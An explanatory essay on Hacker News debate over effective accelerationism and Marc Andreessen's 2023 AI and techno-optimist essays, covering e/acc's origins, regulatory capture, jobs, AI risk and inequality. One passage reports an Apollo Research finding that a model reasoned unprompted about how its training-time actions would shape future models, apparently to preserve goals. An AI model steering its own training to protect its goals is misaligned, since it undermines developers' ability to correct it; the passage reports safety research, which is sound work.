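# Hacker News on effective accelerationism and Marc Andreessen's two technology essays, 2023

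## Hacker News and effective accelerationism in 2023

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement whose members want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. It began on Twitter in 2022 and spread among technologists during 2023. That year Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published two essays in a similar spirit: "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. Programmers, start-up founders and other readers argued about the movement and both essays on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Only one of those threads, with 47 comments, is available in full, and reactions from elsewhere on the web cannot replace the rest.

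### How Hacker News works

Anyone with an account can submit a link to Hacker News. Other users can click an arrow to give it a point and can comment beneath it. Replies nest under the comments they answer, so one objection often grows into a long branch. According to the site's *FAQ*, the software ranks front-page stories by dividing each story's points by a power of the time since its submission, so a story has to keep gaining votes to hold its place. The same formula ranks the comments in a thread. User flags, anti-abuse software and moderators can then push a story further down.

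Points on a submission do not measure agreement with it. Readers cannot downvote stories, so those who dislike an essay can ignore it, flag it or criticize it in the comments. The site asks people to vote for what they find intellectually interesting, and the moderator who posts as dang has written that a story need only gratify the curiosity of "some segment of the audience". A manifesto can therefore collect hundreds of points from readers who want to see it criticized.

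Users with enough karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes) can vote a comment down, which makes its text fade. If enough users flag a post, it becomes "dead" and is visible only to those who have chosen to see dead posts, though other users can vouch for it and bring it back. Under Hacker News' *Guidelines*, most stories about politics are off topic, and commenters should not sneer or use the site for "political or ideological battle". Moderators mostly enforce these rules lightly. In *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, DeVault (2017) reports a moderator saying that the only intervention they make often is "downweighting", which lowers the rank of a sensational or insubstantial story but leaves it on the front page.

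A story can also drop in the rankings because people are arguing about it. *How ranking works* (2013), an analysis of the site's published code and observed rankings, describes a penalty on stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. The published code multiplies the score by (votes/comments)², though the author suspected that the live site used a cube. A story with 50 votes and 100 comments would keep a quarter of its score under the square and an eighth under the cube. The formula may well have changed since 2013, but the FAQ still mentions software that demotes "overheated discussions". So when a thread about a divisive essay drops off the front page, censorship is only one of several possible explanations, and probably not the most likely.

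AI was already a large subject on the site when Andreessen's June essay came out. beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, counted the titles of new submissions that contain the standalone, capitalised word "AI". Their share was 0.8% in January 2022, first passed 5% in February 2023 and did not pass 10% until May 2025. This is an undercount because it misses titles that mention only OpenAI or ChatGPT. It would include the title of Andreessen's June essay but not that of his October one. Zach Perkel, who works at the AI firm Fractal, counted the AI stories that reached the top ten and found 89 in the last quarter of 2022 and 174 in the first quarter of 2023, according to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025). If Perkel's sample was spread evenly, at around 940 stories a quarter, AI's share of the top ten rose from about a tenth to nearly a fifth.

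### The origins and tenets of e/acc

The founders of e/acc met in late-night audio chats on Twitter. They used pseudonyms, the best known being Bayeslord and Beff Jezos. Fortune (2023) reported that Forbes had identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware start-up Extropic. Bayeslord and Jezos recalled the chats in a 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. Bayeslord remembered audiences of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. Jezos said the group bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

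"EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use reasoning and evidence to do the most good. Part of the movement works on reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. By late 2023, effective altruism's reputation had suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster, whom Fortune (2023) blamed for making the movement infamous. Jezos said of the EAs that the group "decided to troll them a bit", and a participant with the handle Zesty suggested the name effective acceleration. Jezos announced the new movement in a tweet in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he later admitted the announcement was partly a "shitpost".

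The joke reflected a serious worry, which Bayeslord traced to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bayeslord summarised Bostrom's recommendation as a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government, but acknowledged that this was a loose paraphrase. Bostrom's argument concerns what it would take to stabilise the world if some invention made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord thought that people with ideas like Bostrom's were gaining money and political influence, and feared that they would clamp down on technology, including AI.

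*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Beff Jezos, from July 2022, is the fullest early statement of the doctrine. It starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb that energy and give it off as heat. Jezos takes this to mean that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In this account, life spreads because living things do this well, and intelligence helps them find more energy. Jezos describes firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful meta-organisms, as a form of intelligence. Jezos concludes that since this process produces everything from bacteria to civilisation, people should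 help it along, following the "will of the universe".

Two other tenets matter for the later disputes. Jezos opposes top-down control of technology because he thinks regulators use crude models of a system too complex to steer. This version of e/acc also has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos believes intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars, and he welcomes that.

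The word accelerationism predates e/acc. Benjamin Noys, who coined it as a critic, describes the movement in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as an embrace of technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". That best fits the left version, which Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out in a 2013 manifesto. They wanted to take over the technology that capitalism had produced and use it to get beyond capitalism. The British philosopher Nick Land had earlier written about capitalism as a runaway, intelligent process, and did not want people to master it. Jezos credits Land with the idea of capitalism as intelligence. E/acc keeps that idea but does not seek the end of capitalism. Xenogothic, a writer from the older accelerationist milieu, found e/acc embarrassing for this reason, and complains in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that it has removed the "revolutionary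 sentiment" from accelerationism entirely.

### From thermodynamics to an "ought"

The argument in Jezos's notes depends on a physical claim and on a moral one, and both have trouble.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, tests the physical claim against England's own paper. England built on a 1999 result by G. E. Crooks: the more entropy a process releases into its surroundings, the less likely it is to run backwards. In suitable units, the probability of the reverse process divided by that of the forward process is e^(−ΔS), where ΔS is the entropy released. England extended this to compare two possible end states of a system, and found that four things decide which is likelier:

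- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium
- how easily each could revert to the starting point
- how much energy the system dissipates, on average, on the way there
- how consistent that dissipation is from one path to another

E/acc rests on the third of these. The essay's author finds no error in England's derivation, but the other terms can outweigh dissipation and depend on the chemistry of the particular system. In one of the essay's examples, a tree and its patch of soil are sealed off so that only light and heat pass through. Without the tree, the bare soil would turn the same sunlight into heat, so the tree gains almost nothing from the dissipation term. Mercury receives roughly as much total solar energy as the Earth but has no life.

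Jezos's argument is even weaker when applied to the universe as a whole. England's result applies to a system that an outside force keeps supplying with usable energy, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does that. Life is also not very good at producing entropy. By the estimates the essay uses, black holes and the cosmic event horizon hold nearly all of the entropy in the observable universe, and the entropy of the stars is about 44 orders of magnitude lower than that of the horizon. Throwing a tank of nutrients into a black hole would produce more entropy than feeding it to bacteria.

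Even if the physics were right, a tendency in nature is not a reason to assist it. Nature also tended to kill infants, as the essay points out, and people were right to resist that. A reader's comment beneath Beff Jezos's notes makes the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her nutrients ought to return to the ecosystem. A tendency as strong as gravity would also need no movement to help it, and if regulators can hold it back, it is only one of several possible futures, which people have to choose between on other grounds.

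A defender could make the better argument that entropy was never the goal and that the growth of life and intelligence is good in itself. Many people would accept some version of that value, but it needs its own argument because thermodynamics no longer supports it. It also leaves open what kind of intelligence would grow. Jezos says people need not worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them, but the notes give no evidence for this. If it is false, the process he wants to accelerate could end in a universe full of efficient machines and no conscious beings.

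The case against central control is stronger because it doesn't depend on physics. Governments do regulate new technologies with poor information, and competition does find uses for them that no planner foresaw. Jezos supports the point with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. This is why e/acc is enthusiastic about variance, meaning many experiments and few rules. But fitness in Fisher's sense is only success at leaving copies, whether or not the copies do anyone any good. Variance also helps only when a population survives its failures. In the conversation with Andreessen, Jezos granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside". E/acc and the people it mocks disagree mainly about whether one of those downsides could be a failure the population doesn't survive.

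### Accelerationists, safety advocates and left critics

Three parties recur in the arguments of 2023. One is the *accelerationists*, who include e/acc's founders and sympathisers such as Andreessen. He described himself to the founders as an "un-ironic accelerationist" and wanted faster growth after fifty years of stagnation. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists). Some of this rhetoric overstated the disagreement. Bayeslord wrote that e/acc did not oppose work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and called "reliability engineering" valuable.

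*Safety advocates* hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction and that its development needs safeguards. For years they were a small group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the forum LessWrong and effective altruism. In March 2023, as The New Atlantis recounts, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, executives from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The accelerationists were alarmed that the industry's own leaders were now warning of this risk.

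*Left critics* object mainly on grounds of wealth, power, labour and harm that is already happening. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers" when it launched. The technology writer Molly White criticised both effective altruism and e/acc in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, where she complained that the altruists try to take the messy, human part out of moral decisions. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described similar groups in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). Their "doomsayers" are close to the safety advocates, and their "reformers", who worry about problems such as racist policing and software that scores women's résumés lower, are close to the left critics.

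A single commenter may hold parts of more than one of these positions, and who agrees with whom depends on the question. Safety advocates and left critics can both favour regulation but disagree about its purpose. Accelerationists and left critics can both suspect that large AI firms talk about extinction to win regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the firms they govern.

### The "fan club" charge

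Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, has an interest in the debate over effective accelerationism. According to Hacker News, the firm funds the site and in return gets job advertisements for its start-ups, front-page places for their launches, and orange usernames that let its founders recognise one another. The site describes its staff as editorially independent and claims that they moderate less when a story concerns Y Combinator. Garry Tan, who became the firm's chief executive in early 2023 according to Fortune's *Garry Tan*, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) reported that Tan also called Jezos "brother".

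Some critics reject Hacker News because of who owns it. Jamie Zawinski, an early Netscape programmer, calls the site "the fan club of a venture capital investment firm" and urges people to stay away, in a post that avdi.codes' *jwz* reproduces. He points to the site's ownership and Tan's politics but cites no Hacker News threads. Posters on TechTakes, a forum for mocking Hacker News and similar sites, start from much the same premise.

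Users of the site disagree about which way it leans. In a 2025 discussion preserved on frontpage, one commenter complained that criticism of AI draws downvotes, and another that praise of AI does. A third accused habitual flaggers of burying anything critical of big technology companies. Someone else asked for examples of good critical comments that users had flagged, and said the flagged comments they had seen all broke the rules. This discussion isn't evidence about 2023, but it does show that a user's sense of being outnumbered is an unreliable guide to the site's leanings. The 2023 threads are a better test. If Zawinski is right, a famous investor defending technology and markets, with Y Combinator's chief executive on the same side, should have found a friendly audience there.

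## The June essay: Why AI Will Save the World

Searches have found no Hacker News threads on the first of Andreessen's essays or on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reply to it. Such threads would have given an early indication of how that audience received Andreessen's argument.

Andreessen published the essay on 6 June 2023 on the website of his firm, a16z. AI executives had signed the statement on extinction risk the month before. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023), Andreessen told Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Thompson wrote that he generally agreed with Andreessen on AI but had tried to push him on a few of his arguments.

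### The promised benefits

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) begins by describing AI as a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". His case for its benefits starts from the claim that smarter people tend to do better at school and at work, live longer and resolve conflicts more easily. He estimates that people have used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years, and concludes that a technology that adds to everyone's intelligence should improve almost everything. He predicts that every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor, every scientist will have an AI collaborator, and generals will have AI advisers whose better judgement reduces deaths in war. He calls developing AI "a moral obligation".

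Part of this inference is weak because some advantages of intelligence are relative. If both sides of a negotiation use the same AI, they can't both get the better of the deal. The writer Alan Jacobs, in an annotated copy of the essay, objects that Andreessen lists what intelligence has achieved but leaves out weapons. Jacobs also doubts the claim about war, since leaders who kill many people often mean to, and better information would help them do it. WIRED made a similar point in a passage quoted by the futurist Gerd Leonhard (2023) in *Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"*, saying that an infinitely helpful assistant could help its owner commit genocide as readily as it could help design a better factory. The benefits could still be enormous, but they depend on who uses the system and for what.

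### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen then attributes much of the fear of AI to a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric lighting, cars and radio, though he grants that a panic can be about a real problem. These comparisons are reassuring only if AI is more like electric lighting than nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

Andreessen also asks who gains from the fear of AI, borrowing the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from economics. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists and other devout campaigners wanted alcohol banned because they believed it was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited because the ban shut down their lawful competitors. The Baptists gave the law a respectable purpose, and the bootleggers could benefit from it without conspiring with them or even liking them.

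In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He is describing regulatory capture, in which politicians act on the Baptists' warnings, big companies shape the resulting law, and the public ends up with a cartel. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger than they were in 2008. On a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported on in July, he said an AI firm under such regulation would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". His firm's spokesperson declined to tell the magazine which big companies he meant.

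The mechanism is plausible. A giant company can easily pay for a compliance department that could bankrupt a firm of five people, so it makes sense to ask who is drafting an AI law and who could afford to obey it. The banking example is weaker than Andreessen makes it sound, because the big banks could have grown after 2010 for reasons other than Dodd-Frank.

However, a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Andreessen more or less grants this when he writes that bootleggers exploit the campaigners "even when the Baptists are right". So the story of the Baptists and bootleggers isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If AI is dangerous, the risk of capture is a better reason to write the rules carefully, perhaps by exempting small firms, than to have no rules.

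Andreessen acknowledges that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and promises to judge the arguments on their merits, but he soon returns to motives when he discusses extinction. He suggests that AI pioneers who voice alarm are boasting about the importance of their work, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that concern about AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult. The second charge stretches the idea of a bootlegger a long way, because a bootlegger gains when the law removes competitors, and a researcher on a grant has none. Researchers can have an interest in sounding alarmed, just as investors have an interest in sounding cheerful. Jacobs points out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. Disconnect, a newsletter that attacked the essay from the left, noted that his firm had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and described AI as the new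 story to replace it.

Financial interest is also an unreliable guide to what people think. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* is by an investor who was also putting money into AI start-ups and agreed "100%" with Andreessen's list of benefits, but it is a rejoinder to the rest of his essay.

The accusation of regulatory capture resurfaced in late 2026. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation for the leading AI developers, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). Amodei fits Andreessen's description of a bootlegger fairly well, since he runs a large AI company and is asking for regulation. But his plan would also restrict Anthropic, and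 whether it would protect the company from smaller rivals depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much compliance costs.

### Whether a machine needs motives to be dangerous

Andreessen's main argument against the fear that AI will cause human extinction is that it rests on a "category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival but did not shape AI, which is mathematics and code that people built, own and control. He writes that AI doesn't want anything "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

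Patel disputed this in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He was answering the June essay, not the October manifesto, since Leonhard had linked to the reply by 28 June. Patel observes that neither the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant nor the reactor itself wanted a meltdown. Viruses have no desires either, yet they kill millions of people. So even if Andreessen is right that AI has no desires, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

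Safety advocates also dispute the claim that AI has no goals. Developers train a language model by adjusting a huge set of numbers to reduce its "loss", a score of how badly it predicts the next word. The model learns the rules of grammar, which nobody programmed into it, because they lower the score. If developers then train it to complete tasks, they reinforce whatever internal processes get the tasks done, which may include some they didn't intend. The resulting model can pursue an outcome without having any feelings about it, as a chess program does when it takes an undefended queen.

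In the line Leonhard quotes, Patel calls the idea that builders completely control their systems "obviously false, and a hacker like Marc should know that". Any programmer has written code that did something unexpected. Jacobs gives the example of chatbots that generated fake court rulings and then assurances that the rulings were real, which nobody had designed them to do. (Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks calling people cultists doesn't answer their arguments.) Even if every owner perfectly controlled their own system, they couldn't control anyone else's, just as a government in full command of its nuclear weapons can't stop another government from firing.

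Andreessen's position has a better defence than the toaster comparison. Nuclear weapons and viruses demonstrably exist, but in 2023 an AI beyond human control did not. On this view, lawmakers should wait for evidence that such a system is possible, just as nobody regulates the laser industry in case someone builds a laser that burns through the Earth's core. This defence relies on AI being weak, which is awkward for Andreessen because he expects it to help cure all diseases, take people to the stars and become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, mistakes in controlling it would matter a great deal.

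He also complains that the safety advocates' position is unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" This is a fair demand. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test for behaviours that would make it more likely, such as a model acting to protect its goals from its developers. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported a related case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it attributed to its developers. That is far from a plan to kill anyone, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding is evidence against Andreessen's statement that AI "doesn't have goals", at least if reasoning and behaviour can show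 that a system has them, but it is little guide to the probability of catastrophe.

Most safety advocates do not want the measures Andreessen attributes to them, which range from a ban on AI to airstrikes on data centres. Jacobs associates the extreme end of that range with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and calls him hardly typical. *Why AI may not save the World*, a reply on LessWrong, is "all for developing" AI but calls for more research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

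### Speech, jobs and wealth

The second fear on Andreessen's list is that AI will ruin society by spreading hate speech and misinformation. He mostly objects to the remedy. He accepts that any platform will have some restrictions, but says that from his "front row seat" on social media he watched small restrictions grow into large ones under pressure from governments and activists. He expects the same of AI "alignment", which he treats as a campaign by the "thought police" to control what machines may say. WIRED noticed that he never denies that AI will spread misinformation. He also lumps alignment researchers in with the thought police, though many of them have little interest in speech codes. Still, he has a point about power. If billions of people get their information through AI, whoever sets its limits will have great influence over them, and without regulation that would be the companies.

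On jobs, Andreessen accuses his opponents of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall. Customers spend what they save on other things, and the firms that make those things hire the displaced workers. Wages rise too, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete to hire them. This is standard economics and a good account of most of the past two centuries.

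Andreessen then extends the argument to an AI that could do all human work. Prices would fall almost to zero, he says, demand would explode, and new industries would hire "as many people and AI as they could". If AI took those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat. But the fallacy concerns how much work there is, and doesn't settle who does it. Human wants may be endless, as he says, quoting Milton Friedman, but if a machine can meet each new want more cheaply than a person can, firms have little reason to hire the person at a wage worth having. Low prices don't help someone with no income. People could still live well in such an economy if they owned a share of the machines or received some of the proceeds.

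Andreessen argues against Karl Marx that the owner of a new technology does best by selling it to as many people as possible. His examples are Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper models, and Microsoft and Google, which were already offering their best chatbots for free. He says competition pushes prices down until everyone has the product, and customers "capture most of the generated value".

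The left critics object that owning a product is different from owning the company that makes it. Leonhard would welcome the growth Andreessen predicts if it went to everyone and "not just to those that own the digital highways". He cites figures showing that higher productivity in the United States has not usually meant higher pay for the average worker, though he admits they are old. He would like a "digital dividend" to share the gains. Andreessen's own example fits this objection: Elon Musk sold cars to a mass market and became, according to the essay, the richest man in the world. Cheap products can raise living standards for everyone while wealth still concentrates. Andreessen replies that inequality comes from housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention blocks new technology. That may explain why those things cost so much, but it doesn't show who would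 own the profits from AI.

### Misuse and China

Andreessen agrees with the last of the five fears, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm ("no question"). He doesn't think a ban could work, because AI is only "math and code" and anyone can learn to build it. Preventing its spread, he argues, would therefore take a totalitarian state. He would rather enforce existing laws against hacking and bioweapons, and use AI for defence. For example, people could counter faked videos by attaching cryptographic signatures to genuine ones.

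Signatures are a sensible remedy for fakes, but defence may not keep up with every threat. A software company can patch its product overnight, while a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute, and prosecuting someone for releasing a pathogen doesn't save the victims. This part of the essay also weakens the toaster argument, since an AI that wants nothing could still help a terrorist kill many people.

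Andreessen ranks Chinese "global AI dominance" as the greatest risk. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling the population and intends to export that model. He answers with Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." He argues that American companies, large and small, should build as fast as they can, and that government should help the West win and place no regulatory barriers on open-source AI.

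Parts of the plan conflict, because Chinese developers can download open-source AI as easily as American students can. The plan also assumes that the winner of the race could control what it built. Patel thinks much of the harm from China winning would come from its neglect of alignment, though one could argue that an authoritarian government has an especially strong reason to want obedient machines. Either way, if speed makes these systems harder to control, the West could win the race and still suffer the catastrophe that safety advocates fear.

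## The October manifesto and its list of enemies

In June Andreessen had argued against fears about AI one by one, but in October he mostly stated what he believed. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published on 16 October, runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, many of them strings of one-sentence declarations. The phrase "We believe" appears 113 times, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023). Instead of endnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" whose work, he promises, will turn the reader into a techno-optimist. They include Adam Smith, the physicist Richard Feynman and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Beff Jezos, who endorsed the manifesto, and Bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and their handles begin with an @ sign.

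### The techno-capital machine

Andreessen names three sources of economic growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from Nick Land.

Andreessen describes the machine as a feedback loop. Falling prices free up money for new products and new work, as the June essay argued about jobs, and the best new ideas then lower prices again. The loop requires intelligence and energy, which he expects AI and nuclear power to provide. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. He thinks the population could "quite easily" reach 50 billion.

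The manifesto adds one claim to the June essay's economics, which is that the spiral "never ends". A few centuries of growth can't establish that. Andreessen seems unsure that the spiral will continue unaided, since he defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure" that it does.

He also disagrees with Jezos, who was content for intelligence to leave biology behind. Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. He doesn't explain how they would keep control of machines more capable than they are, which is the problem that worries safety advocates.

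### "A form of murder"

In the section on intelligence, Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been stopped from existing, are "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, replaced "deceleration" with "regulation". Deceleration would include a company's decision to delay its own model, but not a regulation that didn't slow AI down.

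The claim about lives is reasonable, because if AI helps to find a cure, people will die while they wait for it, and nobody will be able to name them. Andreessen's best example of the harm caused by caution is nuclear power. He recalls that President Nixon proposed in 1973 to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and he calls the failure to widely deploy civilian nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society" in his lifetime. The coal plants that kept running instead killed people through air pollution.

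The word "murder" is much harder to defend, because murder requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI down usually want to prevent deaths. If delaying a useful system were murder, rushing out a system that kills people would be murder too.

A better version of the argument would compare the lives at stake on each side. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would mean 10 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). An accelerationist could reply that the benefits would be larger, or that a delay wouldn't lower the risk at all. A safety advocate could also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. The argument depends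 on these quantities, and the manifesto doesn't estimate any of them.

### Twelve names for one campaign

"We have enemies," Andreessen writes near the end. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades, "against technology and against life", under twelve names:

- "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects
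- "sustainability", meeting present needs without using up what later generations will need
- "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards by which some investors judge companies
- "Sustainable Development Goals", the aims on poverty, health and the environment that United Nations members adopted in 2015
- "social responsibility", the idea that companies owe society something besides profits
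- "stakeholder capitalism", running a company for its workers, customers and neighbours as well as its shareholders
- "Precautionary Principle", the rule that people should guard against a serious harm even before they are certain of it
- "trust and safety", the work that online platforms do against abuse, fraud and dangerous content
- "tech ethics", the study of the moral problems that technology raises
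- "risk management", which every bank and insurer practises
- "de-growth", a planned reduction of production and consumption, mainly in rich countries
- "the limits of growth", the argument that a finite planet can't support endless expansion

The enemies on the manifesto's list belong to different campaigns. The Sustainable Development Goals include a target of at least 7% annual growth for the poorest countries, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to growth. Safety advocates focus on existential risk, while tech ethics and social responsibility are closer to the left critics' concerns.

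Those two groups often dislike each other. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs, in an article later discussed on Hacker News, grouped Andreessen with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. It called the group TESCREAL, an acronym that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use for seven overlapping movements. Ozy Brennan objected to the grouping in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, suggesting that Torres's real quarrel might be with analytic moral philosophy. Some left critics thus treated people who worry about existential risk as Andreessen's allies, although he counted them among the enemies of technology.

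Andreessen immediately qualifies the list: "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." He promises to explain to people "captured" by these ideas that their fears are unwarranted, and invites them to become allies. But he also attributes their views to resentment and rage, and accuses fashionable elites of a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death. He calls one opposing position a form of murder, which makes it difficult to separate the idea from the people who hold it.

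Andreessen also lists stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies. Critics on the left would also oppose the last three. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, one of his "patron saints", campaigned for years against nuclear weapons because he feared they could end the human race, which is an existential risk.

Some of Andreessen's fellow optimists thought the list spoiled his case. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), wrote that the list is where the manifesto "loses me", because Andreessen treats people who look for better ways to handle technology's problems as opponents of progress. The objection is a good one, because much of what Andreessen condemns as demoralization is part of making a technology work. A platform that can't keep out fraud will lose its users, for example, and an aircraft prone to crashing won't sell.

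### The thread on the Current Affairs article

Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson published *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) in Current Affairs on 20 October, four days after the manifesto. They called techno-optimism a "blind faith" that justifies the power of elites. The Hacker News thread on the article received 66 points and 47 comments.

Eighteen of the comments responded to the article rather than to another user. By a rough count, ten were against Andreessen, five were for him or against his critics, and three were mixed or unclear. The five may not all support him, since a commenter can think the article is bad without thinking the manifesto is good. Even if the three mixed or unclear comments were added to the five, the comments against him would still outnumber them ten to eight.

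That is weak evidence against the idea that Hacker News users were mostly fans of Andreessen. A headline against techno-optimism attracts readers who already reject it, along with a few who want to defend it. Users discussed the manifesto in a separate thread, where the balance of opinion may have been different.

Hardly any commenters argued about AI extinction or any specific regulation, probably because of the article's focus. Bhalla and Robinson mention AI's racial biases and its capacity for producing hoaxes, but they write mostly about food, vaccines and income. The commenters followed their lead and argued about capitalism.

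### Who gains from technology

The users ethanbond and oceanplexian discussed who gains from technology. Andreessen cites a figure from the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest of society gets the other 98%. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic".

The figure helps correct the idea that an inventor's fortune must come at the public's expense, but it doesn't show how the 98% is divided between rich and poor. The creators' 2% can still be a lot of money. If a technology is worth $5 trillion, their share is $100 billion, which buys a lot of political influence.

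Andreessen writes that "All the machines work for us", and ZeroGravitas asked who "us" means. Bhalla and Robinson, replying to Andreessen in Current Affairs, write that the word often means "me and people like me". Their example is the Covid vaccine. Andreessen lists vaccines among technology's triumphs ("We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines"), but rich countries hoarded doses and refused to waive patent rights, and two-thirds of people in low-income countries were still unvaccinated when the article appeared.

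"We" invented the vaccine, but many of "us" had to wait for it, which shows that inventing something doesn't get it to everyone who needs it. The episode is weaker evidence against markets, since governments did much of the buying and hoarding, and patents are state-granted monopolies. An admirer of Andreessen could blame the state for all of it.

### Poverty and the missing middle

Sneak and skepticATX discussed poverty, where the manifesto and the article contradict each other most directly. Andreessen believes markets are "by far the most effective way" to lift large numbers of people out of poverty. In Current Affairs, Bhalla and Robinson answer with figures from the World Inequality Database. Between 2009 and 2019, the world's total personal income grew by $37 trillion. The richest tenth of people received $8.7 trillion (24%) of that increase, and the poorest tenth received $25 billion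 (0.07%).

The gap is appalling, but it doesn't refute Andreessen. The comparison leaves out the 80% of people between the richest and poorest tenths, who received about three-quarters of the growth. Anyone who climbed out of the poorest tenth during the decade would be in that group, so the comparison can't show how many people did.

The article also makes the gains of the poorest look smaller than they were. Bhalla and Robinson give the average annual gain for the bottom tenth as $5 and compare it with an extreme-poverty line of $694 a year. But at $5 per person, a total of $25 billion would require 5 billion people, far more than a tenth of the world. The figures are consistent only if incomes rose by $5 in each of the ten years, leaving each person about $50 a year better off by the end. That is still a miserable gain for a decade in which the world became so much richer.

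Bhalla and Robinson make a stronger argument when they compare growth with redistribution. They estimate that it takes about $1,400 of global growth to give one extra dollar to someone at the bottom. They cite the World Inequality Lab's calculation that a small tax on fortunes of at least $100 million would raise $581 billion, almost three times current global aid. Transferring money is a much quicker way to end extreme poverty than waiting for growth.

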